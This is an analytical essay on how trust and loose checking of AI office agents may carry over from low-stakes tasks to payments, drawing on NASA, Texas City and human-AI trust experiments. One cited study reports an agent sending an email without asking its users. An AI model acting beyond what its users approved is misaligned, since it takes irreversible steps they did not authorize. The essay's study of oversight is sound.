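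The difference affects what a company should look for. An auditor can catch rule-breaking by comparing what staff do with what the rules require. That comparison would not have revealed the lowered standard at NASA in 1985, because every flight had a signed waiver.

The idea also needs adjusting to fit the advice to start small. Leaving calendar entries unchecked isn't deviance, because company policy allows it, and reasonably so. The practice becomes deviance only when someone extends it to where it doesn't belong, such as large payments. This could happen through flagrant rule-breaking or, as at NASA, with each step properly approved.

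Suppose a company stops checking calendar entries, where a mistake costs up to $50. After a few good months, a manager cites that record to request the same exemption for room bookings, where a mistake costs up to $250. The manager then cites the room bookings to request an exemption for travel bookings, where a mistake costs up to $1,250. If the possible loss keeps growing fivefold, five extensions take it from $50 to more than $150,000. Each request is a modest step from the one before it, and someone approves each one. But with the error and catch rates used earlier, a $5 check is worth making once an error would cost more than about $357, so the company should have refused the second extension, to travel bookings.

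In this made-up example, the company accepts the same error rate for larger and larger losses, whereas NASA accepted more and more damage to the same part. In both cases, people compare each decision with the previous one and lose sight of the original limit. NASA at least had an original limit, since the design allowed for no O-ring damage, but a company that never wrote down which uses its policy covers doesn't have one.

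Rehberger reports that companies are moving toward less oversight, but the passage Willison quotes includes no measurements of this trend.

### What a clean record proves

Up to a point it's reasonable to take comfort from an uneventful record. Suppose that an agent fails with probability p on each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

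(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After n runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

NASA's launch record was weaker evidence of safety than it probably seemed. Vaughan recounts that the presidential commission thought 24 launches without a failure had strengthened the agency's belief that the shuttle was ready for routine operation. But 24 safe flights only show that the failure rate is probably below about 12%, or one flight in eight. Between the return to flight in 1988 and the loss of *Columbia*, the shuttle flew 87 missions safely, which lowers the bound to about 3.4%. Even that long run was consistent with the shuttle's actual record by then, which was two losses in 113 flights, or 1.8%, counting both disasters.

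An office agent builds up a record much faster. After 3,000 calendar tasks with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. Suppose the company then has the agent handle $200,000 payments, and the same bound applies. At a 0.1% failure rate, the expected loss would be $200 per payment. A check that catches 70% of errors would save $140 of that and cost $5, so the calendar record wouldn't justify dropping the check.

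| Clean runs that someone checked | 95% bound on the failure rate | Expected loss per $200,000 payment at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $200 |
| 84,000 | about 0.0036% | about $7 |

The bound is a worst plausible case, not an estimate. The agent may well be much better than 0.1%, and a company that always assumed the worst would never stop checking anything. But the company doesn't know that the agent is better, and at $5 a check it loses very little by continuing to check.

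The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. If staff checked a random one in ten of the 3,000 calendar tasks, and errors in the rest never came to light, then only 300 tasks count and the bound is 1%. The expected loss on a payment could then be as high as $2,000. Some errors come to light without a check, because people turn up to the wrong room and complain. If n is the total number of tasks and q is the chance that an error comes to light, with or without a check, the bound becomes 3/(n × q). If nobody checks an agent's work or notices its errors, q is zero and a perfect record is no evidence that the agent is reliable.

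A company that saves money by not checking an agent's work can't treat uneventful months as evidence that the agent is reliable. It will probably want to, because a log of 3,000 tasks with no reported problems looks the same whether someone checked all of them or none.

Near misses have a similar effect. Suppose that the agent made five mistakes in the 3,000 tasks, and someone happened to fix each one before it mattered. If the company counts these as failures rather than successes, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.35%, and the possible expected loss on a payment rises from $200 to $700. The participants who gave a lucky manager the same rating as a successful one were, in effect, counting a near miss as a success.

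The runs may not be independent, either. A thousand bookings of the same weekly meeting are closer to one test than to a thousand. When the developer replaces the model behind the agent, some of the record is about a different system.

All of this assumes that payments are like calendar entries. If the tasks differ in kind, the bound doesn't carry over, however many calendar tasks the agent has completed without error. Arranging a meeting mostly requires an agent to read dates and names correctly. Paying an invoice may require it to recognize that a supplier's new bank details are fraudulent, which it never had to do on a calendar. Thieves also have much more reason to trick an agent into sending money than into moving a meeting, so the agent may face its first serious attack on the day it starts handling payments.

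### Low injury rates at Texas City

BP, for example, took a good record on one kind of risk at its Texas City oil refinery as evidence about another kind. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

BP's injury rates had improved, but in 2007 an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that the company had mistaken this for evidence of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside tanks and pipes. The US Chemical Safety Board also criticized the refinery's reliance on injury rates. These rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts, and the measures that prevent those, such as handrails and gloves, don't stop a tower from overflowing.

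BP's inference would have seemed natural to many safety managers because of Heinrich's triangle. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would make major ones rarer. If this were true in general, a good record on minor problems would be evidence about major ones, and starting agents on low-stakes tasks would be safer than it looks.

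Critics of the triangle point out that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the original records are lost. The ratio also differs a lot between hazards, since falling from a roof is much more likely to kill someone than tripping on a carpet. And Texas City shows that an organization can reduce minor incidents from one kind of hazard while another kind gets worse.

The triangle is still useful within limits. Heinrich's ratio was originally about accidents of the same kind, but later users applied it to everything that could go wrong at a site. In a 2015 paper, the safety researcher Linda Bellamy analyzed about 23,000 Dutch workplace accidents and concluded that small accidents are informative about the causes of large ones only when both involve the same type of hazard. For example, we can learn about fatal falls from a near-fall on a ladder, but almost nothing about explosions.

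The useful part of an agent's calendar record for the payments team is the errors that could also occur in a payment, such as confusing two people with the same surname. How often the agent booked a room that was too small would mean little for payments. But if it confused surnames three times in 3,000 checked entries, the payments team should know before the first invoice arrives. They will find out only if whoever corrected the entries also recorded what went wrong.

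## How trust earned on one task spreads to another

An AI agent's good record of booking meetings is weak evidence that it will handle payments correctly, but a payments clerk may rely on that record anyway. Trust differs from fading attention, because a clerk who is paying attention can still skip a check, believing the agent will get the payment right. If that belief came from watching the agent book meetings, a habit of light checking has carried over to payments without anyone becoming careless.

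### One AI, three tasks

The experiment closest to this situation is in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In it, 240 American adults worked with one simulated AI on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten questions, and the order of the tasks varied from person to person.

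Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right, on a scale from 0 to 100. They either answered each question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer next to the AI's and gave a new estimate.

Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If one user finishes the first task believing that the AI is right 95% of the time, and another finishes it believing 65%, the first user's estimate at the start of the second task will be 9 to 12 points higher on average, even though neither has seen the AI attempt that task.

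Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they think a rational user would judge the AI afresh on each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. The same AI did all three tasks, and a system built well for one purpose is somewhat more likely to be good at another. The inference failed in this experiment, but participants couldn't have known it would. Users can still carry over too much trust, though the experiment doesn't show how much is too much.

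Trust may not have spread from one task to the other at all. People who generally trust machines more will tend to finish the first task with a high opinion of the AI and start the second with one too. The difference between people was large. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. In an appendix, Biswas and colleagues compare each participant only with themselves, and the carryover effect shrinks to 0.4 points for every 10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

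That comparison probably understates the effect. Someone who happens to start the second task with unusually high hopes will tend to finish it with high hopes too, then start the third at a more normal level. With only two changes of task per person, this pattern looks like the opposite of carry-over and hides some of the carry-over that did occur.

The order of the tasks provides a better test because it was random. Some participants began the travel task right after grammar, where the AI was usually wrong, and others right after pictures, where it was usually right. For every 10 points of actual accuracy on the previous task, starting beliefs were about 0.9 points higher, so people coming from pictures would have started roughly 5 points above people coming from grammar. Differences in personality can't easily explain this. But the AI's accuracy on each task was always the same, so some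 of the gap could come from the subject matter. The gap is also small, given that the AI was three times as accurate on pictures as on grammar.

### How slowly people correct a first impression

A false start would matter little if people quickly learned how good the AI was at the new task. Biswas and colleagues compared participants' learning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Their version treats a starting belief as if it rested on n₀ imaginary earlier answers. After the t-th real answer, the belief should move by

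(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. A stubborn person has a large n₀. To estimate it, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after one more right answer and after one more wrong answer. Participants' beliefs then moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribed.

Suppose n₀ is 10 and two users start the second task 12 points apart. After both have seen the same ten answers, the gap would shrink to 6 points under the formula. If it shrank at half that speed, 9 points would remain.

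Slow learning can help, because a user who reacts weakly to evidence will also take longer to become too trusting during a run of good calendar entries. But participants in the experiment learned the truth after every question, and few offices provide such regular feedback. A clerk who doesn't check an agent's payments gets almost no evidence about them, so trust based on its calendar work could last until somebody notices that $200,000 is missing.

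### From belief to delegation

Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they felt confident in their own ability. These beliefs were most strongly linked to delegation for grammar, where the AI performed worst, and least strongly for pictures, where people already delegated often.

The estimates imply that spreading trust has a real but modest effect on behavior. If a user's opinion of the AI on the first task is 30 points higher, their belief about it on the second is 9 to 12 points higher. Roughly calculated, a user who would otherwise let the AI answer half the questions on the second task would then let it answer about 54% or 55%.

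Trust carried over from another task should matter even less for serious work, at least if people follow the checking rule. Suppose it leads a clerk to expect the agent to get 90% of payments right instead of 80%. That halves the expected errors, so the clerk would expect a check that catches 70% of them to save $14,000 on a $200,000 payment instead of $28,000. The check is still clearly worth its $5 cost. Extra trust of this size could reasonably change whether someone checks a taxi receipt, but not whether they check a large payment.

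For trust to do serious harm, then, something else has to go wrong, such as the clerk becoming almost certain that the agent is right, or deciding on trust alone without considering how bad an error would be. Biswas and colleagues' study can't show how common the second mistake is because it didn't vary the stakes, and a wrong answer about grammar cost participants no more than a small part of a bonus.

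Participants also had to choose between their own answer and the AI's, and couldn't check the AI's answer before deciding, so delegating in this study is not quite the same as failing to check an agent. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether it acted correctly. Someone could be right to trust an agent's arithmetic but wrong to trust its judgment about which invoices to pay.

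### One bad gauge among eight

Psychologists studied a similar question before general-purpose AI existed. The operator of a machine with several automated parts can judge each part on its own record, which researchers call component-specific trust. The operator can also treat the parts as a single unit and trust them all to a similar degree, which is called system-wide trust.

Early evidence suggested that people trust each part of an automated system separately. In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three automated subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People's trust in the other two didn't suffer, according to *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022).

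Later experiments mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges, each with an automated aid for spotting faults, during a simulated drone flight. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to combine their experience of both into a single impression of the whole system.

With two gauges, though, a bad aid is half of the system, so it would be odd if people ignored it. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, three of them with perfect aids, and still found system-wide trust, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) used eight. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory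 in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes the same kind of design, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven never made a mistake. People relied less on the perfect aids too, and the effect was stronger when the bad aid raised false alarms than when it missed real faults.

These researchers were mainly worried about pilots ignoring good equipment. But if people form one impression of a whole system, the faulty aid should also gain trust it hasn't earned. The average reliability of the eight aids is about 96%. A pilot who assumed that figure for every aid would underrate each of the seven perfect ones by 4 points and overrate the faulty one by 26.

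An agent that does seven minor jobs perfectly and gets 70% of payments right would have the same average. Someone who judged it only by that average would trust it too much with payments, which is the worst case for starting small. But people don't average completely. In several of the studies that Lopez and colleagues review, participants lost more trust in the faulty part than in the others, so they could evidently tell the parts apart to some degree.

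### Spreading distrust is a different matter

Most of this research shows that distrust spreads, which would usually make people check more. If a payments clerk becomes warier because a calendar agent invited the wrong person to lunch, starting small has worked as its advocates hope. Carry-over requires trust to spread, and evidence that distrust spreads doesn't show that trust spreads as easily.

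The evidence that distrust spreads from one device to others is fairly strong. Rice and colleagues asked 120 people to imagine a four-hour drive in a rental car. Some read a version in which the low-fuel light came on when the tank was nearly full. Compared with people who read about an uneventful trip, they reported less trust in the light and in other devices, including the power steering and antilock brakes, even though they had no information about how reliable those were. A similar story about oxygen masks dropping by mistake on a flight lowered trust in the aircraft's other automation.

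In this case, distrust spread from a minor function, the fuel light, to the brakes, whose failure can kill. That is a shift toward caution, though, and the participants only answered a survey. Real drivers might say they trust the brakes less and then drive exactly as before.

Distrust also spreads between tasks when people have small amounts of money at risk. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants judged whether a simulated AI had answered trivia and math questions correctly, and bet up to 10 cents on each judgment. After the AI gave a run of confident wrong answers in one subject, bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents. Bets on the other subject fell by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, although the AI had not made such errors there.

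Distrust can even spread to systems unrelated to the one that failed. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) gave people several algorithms for different tasks, such as forecasting and sorting things into categories. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made participants less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a bad experience lowers people's general confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found something similar in 13 studies of AI in public services, with 3,724 participants. People generalized more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a human's, apparently because they see algorithms as members of one group.

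Neither of these last two studies shows that an algorithm's success makes people trust other algorithms. The experiment with three tasks is better evidence because its AI was very good at one task and very bad at another, so either success or failure could affect what people expected of it on the next task. People coming from the picture task started with higher expectations than people coming from the grammar task, but the estimates don't show whether success raised expectations, failure lowered them, or both.

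Whether trust or distrust spreads probably depends on how the minor tasks go. If an agent makes obvious mistakes with a calendar, people will be on their guard. But agents are usually right, and many of their errors go unseen when nobody checks their work. An organization that starts with minor tasks is therefore more likely to develop trust than distrust. Unfortunately, researchers have studied how trust spreads less than how distrust does.

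### Do mistakes on easy tasks raise the alarm?

One might hope that if an agent makes even a few errors on minor tasks that a child could do, nobody will trust it with difficult ones.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them 50 cents.

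The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen it fail on hard ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had reasonably expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more, since earlier studies had found that people think a system less accurate when it fails at something easy.

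The bids also changed little overall. If participants bid roughly what they thought a chance at 50 cents was worth, they expected to succeed 54% of the time after seeing the tool fail once in ten tries, and 42% of the time after seeing it fail five times. Their expectations fell by only 12 points, while the tool's observed success rate fell by 40. Some of this gap may reflect doubts about their own ability, because they had to write the tool's instructions, but it fits the slow learning in the experiment with three tasks.

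Errors on easy tasks may still alarm people more than errors on hard ones, despite this result. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants responded significantly more to errors on easy diagrams. In a conference abstract, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments in which people became less likely to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a blatant mistake, one that even a non-expert would confidently recognize. The errors on easy diagrams may not have been blatant enough to have this effect.

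Easy tasks can also be high-stakes. Copying an account number is easy, but a mistake could cost $200,000. Anthis and colleagues varied how hard the diagrams were but paid the same for all of them. They also used only diagrams, and leave to future work whether a pattern of errors in one field affects reliance in another.

### Why one company-wide agent is a likely carrier

Trust seems to spread more easily when people think they are dealing with the same system. Biswas and colleagues told participants that one AI was doing all three tasks, and a single AI answered both kinds of question in the betting game. The algorithms in *One Bad Apple* were separate, so people can generalize without a shared identity, but it gives them an obvious reason to.

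The interface also affects how trust spreads. Lopez and colleagues had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated house. Half used a single voice assistant for every room, and half used a different assistant in each room, with its own name and voice. Everything worked at first, but then the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time. Both groups lost trust in the living room. Trust in the other rooms barely changed among students with four assistants, but it rose from about 46 to about 65 out of 100 among students with one.

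This looks more like a contrast effect than a sign of system-wide trust, with three reliable rooms seeming better once there was a bad one to compare them with. Lopez and colleagues infer system-wide trust because a change in one room affected opinions of the others, but a system-wide loss of trust should have lowered those opinions. The experiment does suggest that a shared voice links people's opinions of different functions, but it doesn't show that those opinions move in the same direction. The number of voices had no detectable effect on how often students used the automation.

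Superficial differences between agents may not be enough to make people judge each one separately. In another experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, participants worked with four drones that differed in color, size and wing shape. Distrust of one still spread to the rest, presumably because participants saw them all as drones.

Trust should also spread more easily between similar jobs, since success at one is better evidence about the other. The gauges in the flight experiments all did much the same work. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) also hypothesizes that trust in a robot transfers more readily to easier tasks and distrust to harder ones. If that also holds for office agents, it is mildly reassuring, because a company that starts small usually moves from easier work to harder work.

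A company that uses one general-purpose agent for everything has most of these features. The agent has the same name and the same confident style on every task, and employees type every request into the same window. The tasks also look alike, because booking a room and paying a supplier both begin with a sentence in plain English and end with a message that the job is done. The clerk sees these similarities every day, but the screen doesn't show the most important difference, which is that only paying the supplier requires the agent to recognize a fraudulent invoice.

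Companies differ from these experiments in two ways, which may have opposite effects. The first is time. Most of the experiments ended within an hour or so, and Lopez and colleagues note that the few studies lasting several days are among the few in which people judged each component separately. Employees who use an agent for months may learn what it is good at, if they find out about its mistakes.

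Every participant also decided alone, from personal experience. In a company, the clerk who pays the invoices may never have used the calendar agent, but someone else may decide how closely to check its work. A manager whose calendar has run smoothly for six months can approve the agent for payments for the whole department. The manager's trust then determines how much checking is done by people who never had a reason to share it. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

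## When people and organizations check more because more is at risk

The most natural reason to doubt that loose checking carries over to high-stakes uses is that people may check more carefully when they can see that more is at risk. Someone who barely glances at a calendar entry may still read a $200,000 payment request twice.

### What counts as a habit

Psychologists who study learning use "habit" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, to mean an action that a familiar situation triggers automatically, even when the person no longer wants the result. Raising the stakes therefore tests whether light checking has become a habit. A clerk who checks lightly because little is at stake will check more carefully when a lot is at stake, but a clerk who does it out of habit will keep checking lightly.

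The laboratory version is the outcome-devaluation test, which psychologists developed with rats:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers any food, so the rat can't learn anything new during the test.

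After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want than for food they still want. After very long training, they keep pressing for the unwanted food, which researchers call a habit.

Long training ought to do the same to people, but this has been surprisingly hard to show. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues showed it in an experiment published in 2009. People who had practiced for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten too much of, while people who had practiced for one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, reports five later attempts that all failed to show the effect, including two close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

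In one of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practiced each response twice and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. Both groups largely stopped pressing the pedal for that wrist, and the extra practice made no significant difference. In another, participants who had pressed keys about 8,600 times over three days stopped pressing for a snack they no longer wanted as readily as those who had pressed about 1,900 times in one day.

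Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that snacks were part of the problem, since a person who is full may still want to earn sweets for later. *The evaluation of devaluation* used money instead, so pressing the wrong key now cost participants something. Among 107 students, three days of practice again produced no more habitual responding than one day, and those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that a second standard test, in which pressing starts to prevent the reward, doesn't detect new habits in people either.

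Taken at face value, this is evidence against carry-over. If people still notice that the consequences have changed after thousands of repetitions, they may also notice after six months of calendar entries.

But three days is a short time. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, and they warn that longer training might have worked in their own experiments. Their participants also had to stop doing something that had become pointless, whereas the clerk has to start doing something that has become worthwhile. Clicking "approve" is probably the closest office equivalent to pressing the lever.

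### Old responses under time pressure

People do act on habit when they have no time to think. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, in which one group practiced matching four pictures to four keys over 4,000 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When participants had to answer very quickly, the practiced group pressed the old keys more often than a group with little practice. When they had more than about 600 milliseconds, the two groups did equally well.

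Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, got a similar result with swapped keys after six days of practice. But in a devaluation test, time pressure didn't clearly bring the old responses back. Even with less than half a second to prepare, participants withheld their response on about 83% of the trials where they should have.

A practiced response may persist, but a moment's thought is usually enough to override it. Nobody has to approve a payment within half a second, so people have time for that thought. But a person who has seen hundreds of approval prompts can click "allow" almost that fast, which may not leave enough time to think.

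Over the six days, participants in the devaluation experiment stayed very accurate at choosing the right response but partly forgot what each response was for. Their score on a test of which picture led to which result fell from 93% to 79%. Rafei and colleagues hadn't set out to study this forgetting. Participants who remembered less tended to make more slips, but this link was only significant after the researchers excluded two people who hadn't followed the instructions. With just 29 participants, this is weak evidence at most. A clerk who has approved agents' requests for months without thinking about their consequences may similarly be quick and practiced but only vaguely remember what a mistake would do.

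Familiar surroundings can also trigger habits. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a stronger habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there, even when it was stale, but the strength of their habit made no difference in a meeting room. If an agent's payment requests appear in the same window as its calendar requests, with the same button underneath, the clerk may approve the payments out of the habit formed on calendar requests.

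### Putting a price on errors

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) varied the stakes while people worked with an AI. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's opinion, which was wrong about half the time. The analysis included 85 people, 40 of whom received fixed pay. The other 45 could earn bonuses but lost $0.80 for each error in one block of reviews and $0.10 for each error in the other.

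When people stood to lose $0.80 on a review, they were more likely than people on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, and about as good at keeping their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. On the $0.10 reviews, the same people were worse than those on fixed pay at resisting the AI's bad advice. This looks like a sensible way to ration effort, since within about half an hour they were more careful where mistakes cost more.

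The effects are tiny, though. Haduong and Smith report rank-biserial correlations of 0.023 for the improvement at high stakes and −0.021 for the worse resistance at low stakes, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 0.023 means that a randomly chosen high-stakes result would be better than a randomly chosen low-stakes one only 2.3 percentage points more often than it would be worse. With 85 people, an effect that small could not reach statistical significance if each person counted once. The test presumably treated every decision as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

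Higher stakes didn't make people more accurate. They got 48% of the $0.80 reviews right and 49% of the $0.10 reviews, about the same as chance. The task may have been too hard for extra care to help. The closest thing to a replication is Haduong and Smith's own second experiment, in which 76 people also saw explanations of the AI's advice. The improvement at high stakes was no longer significant, but people were again worse at resisting bad advice when only $0.10 was at stake.

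In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) had 245 people guess whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right 15 times out of 20. Participants earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost either 20 or 5 points for each wrong one, depending on their group. Every 20 points were worth five cents. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate whether each person's trust in the AI was low, medium or high at each step.

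Trust was slightly more stable when the stakes were higher. The chance that a person's trust stayed at the same level from one question to the next was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The AI's recent performance was also a better predictor of whether people followed its advice than the details of the question and the stakes were. If anything, this supports carry-over, because a clerk who starts using the agent for payments with too much trust in it would take longer to lose that trust. But the differences are small, and each participant faced only one level of stakes, so the results don't show how a person's trust changes when the stakes rise.

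Both experiments may also understate how much more people check when more is at risk. Someone choosing between two answers should pick the likelier one however much a mistake costs, so higher stakes gave participants no reason to rely on the AI less, and they could respond only by thinking harder. A payments clerk has better options, such as phoning the supplier, which become worth the trouble when a lot of money is involved.

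### Serious errors and irreversible actions

Telling people that an AI's job is important doesn't necessarily make them trust it less. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people play either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. An AI classified 14 images, and for most participants it raised one false alarm, either serious or minor. The setting had no significant overall effect on trust. Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 when the error was serious and 3.27 when it was minor.

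The setting did matter in combination with the severity and timing of an error. In the military version, a serious error on the last image lowered trust sharply compared with most other conditions, while the social media version showed no such drop. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," one participant wrote. This strong reaction came after people had seen the error, which would be too late for a company whose first serious error is a lost payment. Freel and colleagues also measured only reported trust, and a person can report less trust without checking more.

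In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students used a real agent to find a deadline, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. They distinguished clearly between these tasks. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without asking.

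The researchers conclude that irreversibility and visibility to another person together mattered more than stakes alone. They had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet students were happy to let the agent do it. This makes sense because the agent only recommended a file, and the student still decided whether to submit it. If stakes include whether anyone can undo an error, the email was arguably the riskier task, and the students judged the risk well.

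This is fairly good evidence that an agent's users don't treat all its work alike. It also fits with the Python study, whose interviewees said they checked more when the work was important. But neither the students' reported need to verify the results by hand nor the supervision they thought necessary differed significantly between tasks. The students wanted the agent to stop and ask before sending an email, but that doesn't show whether they would have read the hundredth draft carefully.

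### Answering for mistakes

Stakes can also be personal. An employee who would have to explain a bad payment to the finance director has a reason to check payments, even though the money belongs to the company.

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied whether this kind of accountability reduces automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested it in two groups of people and linked the benefit to whether participants felt accountable. For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Telling pilots they would be held accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check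 the automation against other instruments.

The second finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers didn't assign the feeling, and conscientious pilots probably both feel more accountable and check more. Assigning accountability may have had no effect on checking because professional pilots already feel strongly responsible, so an experimenter's instructions added little. An office worker supervising an agent may feel less responsible to begin with, so accountability could have more effect on office workers than on pilots. But a company can't assume that naming a responsible person will make that person feel responsible.

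### Do organizations tighten up?

A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat suggests that companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of organizations using autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live systems based on automated tests, without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

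Companies had reason to be careful. Among those that test agents before release, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers. Some companies, including Amazon, have also tightened their rules.

However, it's unlikely that so many companies changed their minds in a month. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, with only 140 people in August. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Plumb points out that the figure also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so the different mix doesn't explain the whole drop. But the August decision-makers weren't the same people as the July ones. The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools also nearly doubled in that month, from 31% to 59%, which suggests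 that the surveys reached rather different companies.

Even if the shift was real, the survey can't show that it happened because more was at risk. Many respondents were describing plans. Those who already skipped human review did so for specific low-risk agents or changes, where skipping it may be appropriate. More companies expected to keep human approval, but the share expecting human review to be their fastest-growing reliability expense barely changed (31% in July and 30% in August). If a company keeps the approval step but doesn't pay for reviewers' time, its reviewers may end up clicking "approve" 97 times in 100.

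### Learning from harmless mistakes

Starting with low-stakes tasks could make people better at high-stakes work. In error management training, trainees explore a task with little guidance, and instructors encourage them to make mistakes and learn from them. The usual alternative is to give trainees step-by-step instructions so that they avoid mistakes. Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies of error management training, with 2,183 participants, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*. On average, people trained this way performed 0.44 standard deviations better than the comparison groups. On new tasks structured differently from the ones they had practiced, the advantage was 0.80, which would put the average trainee ahead of about 79% of the comparison group.

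In an experiment in *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, people trained to avoid errors did better during training than people encouraged to make errors and learn from them, but they did worse on new tasks afterward. This is encouraging for the advice to start by giving AI agents minor tasks such as managing calendars, since mistakes there do little harm and handling payments would later be a new task.

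But trainees in these studies made the errors themselves and had to recover from them, whereas a person supervising an agent may never know that it booked the wrong room. According to the same thesis, the benefit also tends to be larger when the task gives clear feedback. A company that lets an agent manage calendars and never looks at the results doesn't learn from the agent's mistakes. To get the benefit, staff would have to look for the agent's errors and work out why they happened, which is roughly the opposite of the loose checking that saves time on minor tasks.

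### Checking more can still mean checking too little

At most, these studies show that people check more when more is at stake, which doesn't refute carry-over. Suppose a clerk catches 10% of an agent's calendar errors and 50% of its payment errors, but would have caught 70% of the payment errors without the months of calendar work. The clerk checks payments more carefully than calendar entries, but loose checking has still carried over. If 2% of payments contain an error and each missed error loses the full payment, this carry-over costs the company an average of $800 per $200,000 payment.

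To measure whether habits carry over, researchers would have to vary what people did before the stakes went up. Haduong and Smith came close, because they randomized whether participants did the $0.80 reviews or the $0.10 reviews first. But their main results don't compare the two orders, and with only 45 people split between them, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

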